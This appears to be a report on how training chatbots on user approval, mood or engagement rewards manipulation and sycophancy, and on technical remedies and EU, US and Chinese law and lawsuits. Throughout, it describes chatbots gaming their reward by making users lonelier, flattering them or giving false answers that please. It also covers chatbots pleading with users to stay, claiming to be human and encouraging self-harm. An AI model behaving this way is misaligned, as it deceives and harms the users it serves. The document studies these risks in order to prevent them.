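A developer can go further by removing affect from the reward and using it only as an alarm that prompts staff to read conversations when signs of distress increase. Training then no longer favours a reply because it pleases people, but the model also stops learning directly from their reactions. An alarm for distress will miss people whom the chatbot has deceived into feeling happy. If staff keep replacing models until the alarm stops, the alarm gradually becomes an optimisation target.

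### Removing the reward for changing people

These limits don't stop a chatbot from getting more reward by first making its user easier to please. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose calculating the reward as if the system had not changed certain parts of the user's state, such as political beliefs. They call these parts "delicate", meaning that designers can't easily say what the parts should be and that deliberately influencing them could easily do harm.

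The companion chatbot that made a contented woman lonely shows how this works. Let s̄ₜ be the mood she would have been in at step *t* if the chatbot had followed some harmless default behaviour. The new objective is

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s̄₁, a₁) + … + r(s̄_(H−1), a_(H−1)).

A friendly reply earned a reward of 0.5 from a contented user and 0.9 from a lonely one, and the hurtful remark earned 0.3. Under the new objective, every later reply earns the reward a contented user would have given it.

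| Replies that count (H) | Always friendly | Remark first, ordinary reward | Remark first, path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 9.8 |

The remark never increases the chatbot's reward, and the developer didn't have to decide which moods are good. The chatbot can still respond to moods that it didn't cause. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a program that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific program takes the long way and gets a reward of 1, but if the person happens to fall in, it uses the short path.

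The developer has to estimate what the user's mood would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default system, assuming a rule for how moods usually change, or assuming the mood stays at its current value. Beyond a single step, the developer can't find the right figure through experiments alone and so depends on a model of the user.

The method also removes only the incentive to influence people. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, it slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The drift continued because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their approach is safe only if the user's state is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad, which is a strong assumption to make about the mood of someone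 in a crisis.

Good influence also loses its reward, so a chatbot that encouraged a lonely man to join a choir would get no credit for his later cheerfulness. Beliefs are even harder to handle, because any answer to the tenant's question works by changing what she believes. If the developer treats her beliefs as delicate, true and false answers both lose their credit. Someone must still decide which parts of a person to treat as delicate.

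A preference-shift penalty discourages a recommender from influencing its user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues added two terms to a simulated recommender's reward. One measures how much the user would have valued the chosen items with her original preferences. The other measures how much she would have valued them with the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows the results for a recommender with a long horizon.

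| Value of the chosen items, judged by | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Her preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the simulated users ended up enjoying items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. Removing that effect reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call "slight" but a company might not. They also had some success when they trained a model of the users from records of past choices, as a real company would have to do. But they built the simulation so that changing preferences would increase engagement, and nobody knows how well the method would work on real people.

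Random recommendations are also a strange standard for how people's tastes would develop naturally. A penalty based on them could make a music service less likely to help someone discover jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that their approach will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

A short horizon is much simpler, since the developer stops counting later rewards. As earlier simulations showed, this weakens the incentive to invest in a user's future mood, but a reply can still mislead her before she rates it. A short horizon also hides delayed benefits. For example, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-like videos would have looked like a mistake after three weeks.

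A developer could combine hindsight ratings with short horizons, although the two may seem to conflict. The chatbot would earn reward for how the tenant's claim turned out, but not for how gratefully she reacted to its next ten messages.

### Published rules and judge models

A developer can have a language model judge a reply against written principles instead of asking users whether they liked it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains the reward model on such judgements. The choice of principles then matters a great deal, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs.

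OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company won't allow its models to be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. It tells the model not to flatter users and to respect their relationships with other people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses a rule called "No other objectives", under which the model should act for the user's benefit and not pursue revenue or time on the site when these don't benefit the user.

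In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has support elsewhere.

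Published rules let outsiders compare a company's promises with its product, but they don't guarantee that the model will follow them. OpenAI admits that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, notes that behaviour depends partly on how design decisions generalise, sometimes in unintended ways. Rules for a model also don't bind the people who choose between versions, who may still pick the one that brings the most users back.

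Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily remove their bias. A model trained on human preferences can learn the human preference for agreement, as many public reward models seem to have done. It can also make the same mistakes as a user if it has only the information the user has. In the shopping experiment, a language model supplied the training ratings, and it rewarded false claims just as a misled customer might. Showing the same model the outcome fixed much of the problem.

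This suggests that the judge's information matters at least as much as its principles, but more information may not be enough. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a judge that was told the booking tool had failed still missed much of the subtler steering. To test directly for inherited bias, researchers could have people and a judge model rate the same emotional conversations before and after being told the outcomes.

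### Testing before release

Liang and colleagues tested their shopping chatbots for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the one trained on hindsight scored 0.667. The differences are in the expected direction but small, and hindsight training left most of the sycophancy in place.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, which required it to test for more than factual errors. That October, it updated ChatGPT's responses to psychosis, mania, self-harm and emotional reliance. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI says it will add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support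 or interfere with daily life. OpenAI trained the model to respond to these signs by encouraging users to contact other people and seek professional help.

Based on its own tests and reviews by clinicians, OpenAI reported that the new model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards than earlier versions. These figures measure how well the model meets OpenAI's standards, so they don't show whether users become less dependent. They are also weak evidence about newer models, because the model tested dates from October 2025.

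Tests for manipulation can use situations in which a manipulative reply would increase engagement. A company could have a simulated user say goodbye to every candidate model, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, or it could continue real conversations that preceded a delusional spiral, as in *DelusionEval*. Repeating each conversation with a confident user and a dependent one would show whether the model treats vulnerable people differently.

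Averages can hide such differences. Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful replies from 5% to 15% for the most vulnerable 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate rises from 5% to 5.2%. With 10,000 conversations per version, that increase is smaller than the usual random variation. But in the about 200 conversations per version that involve vulnerable users, the 10-point increase would be more than three times the usual variation.

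Some platforms do look beyond the average. Cunningham and colleagues describe a proposed change to YouTube's recommender that aims to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who see the most of it. But a company that checks 100 groups at the usual 5% threshold will get about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. A more serious problem is that the company has to know who is vulnerable. A record of lonely or delusional users is sensitive, and a chatbot trained on their reactions could use the same information to target them.

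### Who decides that a user is mistaken

Many of these remedies let a company disregard what people say they like. A user could reasonably call this paternalism, meaning interference with her choices for her own good without her consent. She is an adult who has read the reply and thinks it helped, and the engineers who decide to discount her reaction have never met her. Perhaps she spent years with a partner who told her that everything was her fault, and this is the first reply she has had that takes her side.

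The company may also have its own motives, and could call a colder chatbot "healthier" mainly to avoid lawsuits. If it can discount approval that comes from a delusion, it can also discount approval of an unpopular opinion by calling the opinion a delusion. Even sincere graders make questionable judgements, as Anthropic's did about the hungry user who wanted the chatbot to decide for her.

Companies can answer the charge that ignoring ratings is unusual interference by pointing out that they influence the result whatever they train a chatbot on. Training on hearts, for example, favours people who give hearts over those who don't. Users can also still ask for praise when a rating is left out of the reward. But none of this shows that the company's idea of a good reply is better than the user's.

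The case for discounting a rating is much stronger when the rating depends on a factual mistake. The tenant liked the false answer only because she believed it would get her money back. Rewarding the true answer serves her own aim, and her rating a week later would confirm this, so nobody has to overrule her values. But in many conversations, the rating doesn't depend on a factual mistake. After a quarrel, people can agree about what each sister said and still disagree about who should apologise.

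Users could also choose for themselves, for example by asking for blunt criticism, gentle encouragement or a reminder to stop after an hour. OpenAI says it makes as many of its rules as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. Letting people choose respects their differences better than one policy for everybody, but few people change settings, so the company's default decides for most users. At Meta, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Someone deep in a delusion might also choose "always believe me", and that choice would deserve less deference than a preference for cheerful replies.

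Anthropic's standard of reflective endorsement is what the person would approve of after thinking it over. This is attractive because the standard remains the person's own. A man who sends a chatbot 80 messages about a mole may agree, once calm, that he wanted a doctor's appointment. Still, someone has to decide when he is calm enough and what he should know by then. If a model predicts his considered view, the company is acting on its own guess about him. If he reflects with the chatbot's help, the chatbot may shape his answer. People can also reflect badly and feel guilty about harmless comforts.

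Outside standards could limit the company's discretion. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise Anthropic for leaving ethical terms undefined and recommend basing them on human rights law. Users would then have a firmer standard to appeal to than a company's idea of wellbeing. But broad rights don't settle most everyday questions, such as how much encouragement to give a nervous novelist.

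A partial solution is to let users choose a chatbot's tone without changing the facts it gives them. A chatbot set to be warm would still tell a tenant that her landlord can keep the deposit. Cheng and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this, because a chatbot's agreement affected people's judgement whether or not its tone was warm. But training models to be warmer also made them less accurate, so developers would need to check accuracy at every tone setting.

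Children are a different case, because most people accept that adults may sometimes overrule a child's wishes. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which emphasise prevention and early intervention. To apply them, the company must work out which users are teenagers. If it guesses from users' conversations, some adults will get a chatbot designed for teenagers.

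## Laws, lawsuits and regulators

A law could limit the signals a developer trains on, such as users' heart reactions or happy voices. It could instead limit what the finished system does, for example by forbidding a chatbot to beg users to stay. Or it could require only disclosure, such as a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Limits on behaviour can still affect training, because a company that faces fines for such pleas has a reason to stop rewarding them, whereas a disclosure requirement gives it much less reason to change the reward.

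The table shows what the main rules cover, as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Training signal? | Behaviour? | Disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities | In force | Only indirectly | Yes, if significant harm is likely | No |
| EU ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | In force | Yes, if it infers emotion from the voice, face or body | Yes, if it depends on such inferences | No |
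| EU duty to tell people about emotion recognition | In force | No | No | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | No | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 243 | In force | No | Mainly self-harm and sexual content | Yes |
| New York's companion law | In force | No | Responses to suicide risk | Yes |
| US GUARD Act | Bill before the Senate | No | Mainly a ban on companions for minors | Yes |
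| China's rules on human-like AI (as drafted) | In force since July 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under Article 5(1)(a), the ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

- The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
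- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to be.

The last condition excludes many cases. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine, and a company that released such a chatbot would probably break the law. A companion app that answers a goodbye with "I want to say one more thing" and keeps the user for another minute probably wouldn't. But the Act's preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, so months of such replies might count.

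Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. Loneliness by itself isn't a listed vulnerability, so the ban might not cover a chatbot that tries to keep lonely adults talking.

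A company can break the EU AI Act's rules on manipulation without intending to harm anyone. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognises that a system trained on human feedback may learn manipulative techniques because they can be used to game that feedback. Regulators could therefore cite a system's training reward to help explain a banned behaviour, but the Act doesn't ban training on human approval.

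Article 5(1)(f) is the only one of these bans that can apply directly to an affect-based reward. It forbids companies to use AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't rely on them to monitor employees' general stress levels. The preschool robot that learned from children's faces would probably be illegal as a commercial product in an EU school, although the Act exempts some systems built solely for research.

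According to the Commission's guidelines, this ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's voice, face or heartbeat, and not from the meaning of what they type. An employer could therefore score workers' typed messages for happiness without breaking the ban, though data protection and employment law would still apply.

Where emotion recognition is legal, Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, except in some law enforcement uses. This duty doesn't require them to disclose that a person's happy tone will also be used to train the next version of the system.

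The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duty to inform people since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect in July 2026, left these provisions in force but postponed many duties for "high-risk" systems until 2 December 2027. These systems include emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban. Their providers will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias and allow human oversight. If a system keeps learning after its release, its provider will also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. This duty could apply to rapid retraining like Cursor's if the reward came from tone of voice, but not if it came from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

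### Would a voice assistant trained on happiness be lawful?

Suppose a company sells a voice assistant to consumers in the EU, scores each user's tone for happiness after every reply, and trains the next version on the scores. This would almost certainly count as emotion recognition under the AI Act because the company infers emotion from voices. The Act's ban on emotion recognition wouldn't apply to ordinary use at home, but it would apply if an employer used the product to infer its staff's emotions.

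The company would have to tell users that it reads their emotions. It would also need a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for recording voices, inferring feelings and reusing the data for training. Consent is the most obvious basis, but users must be free to refuse. Recordings that reveal something about a person's health need stronger protection. From December 2027, the high-risk duties would also apply.

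If the company did all this, the assistant would probably be lawful unless its behaviour broke one of the other rules. Suppose good news made tenants sound happy, so the assistant learned to tell them they would get their deposits back, whether or not this was true. A regulator could investigate the company for misleading consumers. To invoke the manipulation ban, the regulator would also have to show that the assistant used a banned technique and that the harm was significant. Significant harm would be easier to show for a missed medical diagnosis than for a lost deposit.

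A company might argue that its reward model only predicts from sound whether a conversation is good and never identifies an emotion. The argument would be weak if the company had advertised the product as optimising for happiness. It would be stronger if the model learned from later ratings and nobody knew which features of the voice it used. No court seems to have decided this point.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

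The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could then enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on it, and the rules would apply 12 months after they entered into force.

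Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects such decisions, so manipulating users into staying could count as unfair treatment even if they never bought anything. The proposal also recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which might help the lonely adults whom the AI Act's list leaves out.

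The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's online safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that breaking these rules would be unfair in itself, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that the design was likely to distort a consumer's decision.

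The EU's proposed rules on addictive design seem to cover chatbots. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese report on a leaked draft, says the draft covers AI that uses simulated relationships to prolong interaction. After the proposal was published, Centrum.cz's *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času* reported that the rules are meant to cover chatbots that encourage repeated conversations. These are secondary accounts, and negotiators may change the text.

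An off switch would be harder to build for a chatbot than for a feed, because infinite scroll is a separate feature, while a habit learned from users' reactions can affect every reply. The company might have to instruct the chatbot to behave differently or train a second model without the engagement signal. Some members of the European Parliament object to relying on a switch. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes one who calls the opt-out a "historic mistake", while the Social Democratic group wants addictive features to stay off until users consent. Few people changed the default when Instagram offered hidden like counts, which supports these critics.

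### State laws in the United States

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express thoughts of either to crisis services.

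If a chatbot's operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind her at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that she should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for her. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

Lawmakers removed limits on engagement before the bill passed. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. These "rewards" were things a user receives, such as a surprise message, rather than the numbers that train a model. The earlier version would therefore have limited how chatbots behaved but left companies free to train them on conversation length. Companies that did so would have found it harder to comply, because such training favours the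 behaviour that the bill discouraged.

Another California bill, AB 1064, came closer to regulating what chatbots are optimised for. It would have prohibited offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety, or optimise engagement at the expense of certain safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that its broad restrictions could amount to a complete ban on minors using these products.

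New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must tell users of any age that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The reminders interrupt long sessions, but a chatbot can then resume the same clingy conversation.

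A chatbot may also claim to be human even when the company displays an accurate notice beside it. In November 2026, Phillips reported in *The Ticker Tape* that she had asked several companion chatbots whether they were human. One on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", and chatbots on Nomi and Kindroid made similar claims. Phillips works at a British university, so the state laws may not have applied to her conversations, and a few transcripts can't show how common such replies are.

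### Federal inquiries and bills

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* lists the seven companies the FTC contacted: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which owns Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children, among other things. It was using its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published any findings.

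A separate, broader FTC investigation was reported in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, an unnamed source said the investigation would examine unfair and deceptive practices, and probably also harm from AI systems that escape control. The FTC could use its powers over unfair practices to challenge engagement-based training, but nothing reported so far suggests that it has.

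The GUARD Act, one of several bills in Congress on children and chatbots, would bar minors from companion chatbots and make companies verify users' ages. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 in April. The committee kept a disclosure at the start of each conversation but removed reminders every 30 minutes. The bill would keep teenagers away from some emotionally optimised products, but companies could still train the adult versions as before. Companies that make general assistants could also dispute whether their products are "companions" under the bill's definition, which covers chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction.

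The House passed a wider package on children's online safety in late June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds partly to worries about what its sponsor, John Curtis, called "unhealthy emotional dependence" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). None of these bills appears to have become law. Any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its session on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

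### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on AI services that simulate human personalities and interact emotionally with users took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published in December 2025 set out these main duties, though the final wording may differ:

- Providers may not make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a design goal.
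- They may not use emotional manipulation that harms users' dignity or mental health, or "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions.
- They must assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when they find extreme emotions or addiction.
- They must remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use.
- They must let users leave easily, and stop promptly when a user asks to end the conversation.
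- They need separate consent to train models on users' interactions, unless another law allows it.

The duty to let users leave would apply directly to the manipulative messages the companion apps send when users say goodbye. XiaoIce's reply to a woman who had wished it good night, "But I am not sleepy yet", could also become a legal problem.

The rules on design goals and consent address the training signal more directly than the American laws do. But a company could say that its goal is usefulness and that dependence is only a side effect of rewarding longer conversations. Users who want a companion may also agree to whatever terms the company sets. The consent rule would then let the company train on their reactions, including to prolong conversations, as long as it followed the other rules.

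The duty to assess dependence requires records on vulnerable users. A chatbot could use the same kind of records to target those users, so the duty protects them only if the records are not used to calculate the chatbot's reward.

### The cases against Character.AI

In the United States, lawsuits may restrict engagement-based design before legislation does. The best-known chatbot case began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed a dangerous product and failed to respond when her son expressed suicidal thoughts.

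In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero emphasises in TechRadar's *‘Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool’* that the court also treated the chatbot as a product, which allows claims over defective design. She suggests that courts may come to regard addictive features as defects. But the judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so she assumed Garcia's allegations were true and didn't rule on whether the design was defective.

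Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and others brought by families in Colorado, Texas and New York. Law Street Media reports that the companies promised new safety features for users under 18 but didn't announce any payment. The settlements ended the lawsuit that had progressed furthest on these claims without a trial.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies the same month. His complaint alleges that its products prioritize "engagement over child wellbeing" and encourage suicide, isolation and psychological manipulation. An unredacted version, filed on 7 October 2026, adds examples from 2025. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* reports that one chatbot allegedly encouraged a user who was considering self-harm, and another insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation.

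These examples are alarming if accurate, but they are weak evidence about what the company rewarded. The circumstances of the chats are unclear. A chatbot trained to please people would probably not insult them, so the hostile replies may be imitations of cruel characters. But a reward for continued conversation could favour hostility, since angry people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment wrote more.

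Character Technologies has said that it prioritises users' safety, and it has restricted open-ended chats for minors since the conversations took place. Google denies any role in developing the products. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and couldn't, but the test was informal and the product had changed, so the result can't show how it behaved in 2025.

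The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company hopes to use the process to resolve private lawsuits and government investigations together. If it succeeds, these cases may also end without a ruling on its design.

### The suits against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate lawsuit against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Arizona's complaint comes closest to alleging a harmful training signal. The state alleges that OpenAI concealed features that made ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and drew people in to maximise their time on it, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. The attorney general's press release, quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), refers to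 "a trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms safety measures.

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update gives some support to the allegation about sycophancy. The claim about time has less support, because OpenAI denies it and its employees spoke of return visits.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the suits by saying that no system is perfect. He pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). OpenAI has also offered to work with states on industry-wide policies.

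The states rely largely on consumer protection law, so they may be able to win by proving that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, without a court deciding whether training on users' approval was unlawful. The remedies could still affect training. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want orders changing how ChatGPT behaves, especially with young people, as well as penalties and the return of profits. It notes that no court has established the allegations.

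Families have brought similar private cases, some alleging that deaths resulted from "deliberate design choices". In *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, Frances (2026) interviews two psychiatrists who expect companies to dispute causation, blame users for getting round safeguards and invoke free speech. A plaintiff who blames the reward would have to show both that it produced the reply and that the reply contributed to the harm.

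No court appears to have ruled on whether a company may train a chatbot on users' emotional reactions or continued use. The social media verdicts of March 2026 didn't settle the equivalent question for ranking algorithms either. A trial could still reveal evidence that outsiders rarely see, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents about how a company chose its rewards and what its tests found. Settlements usually keep such documents private.
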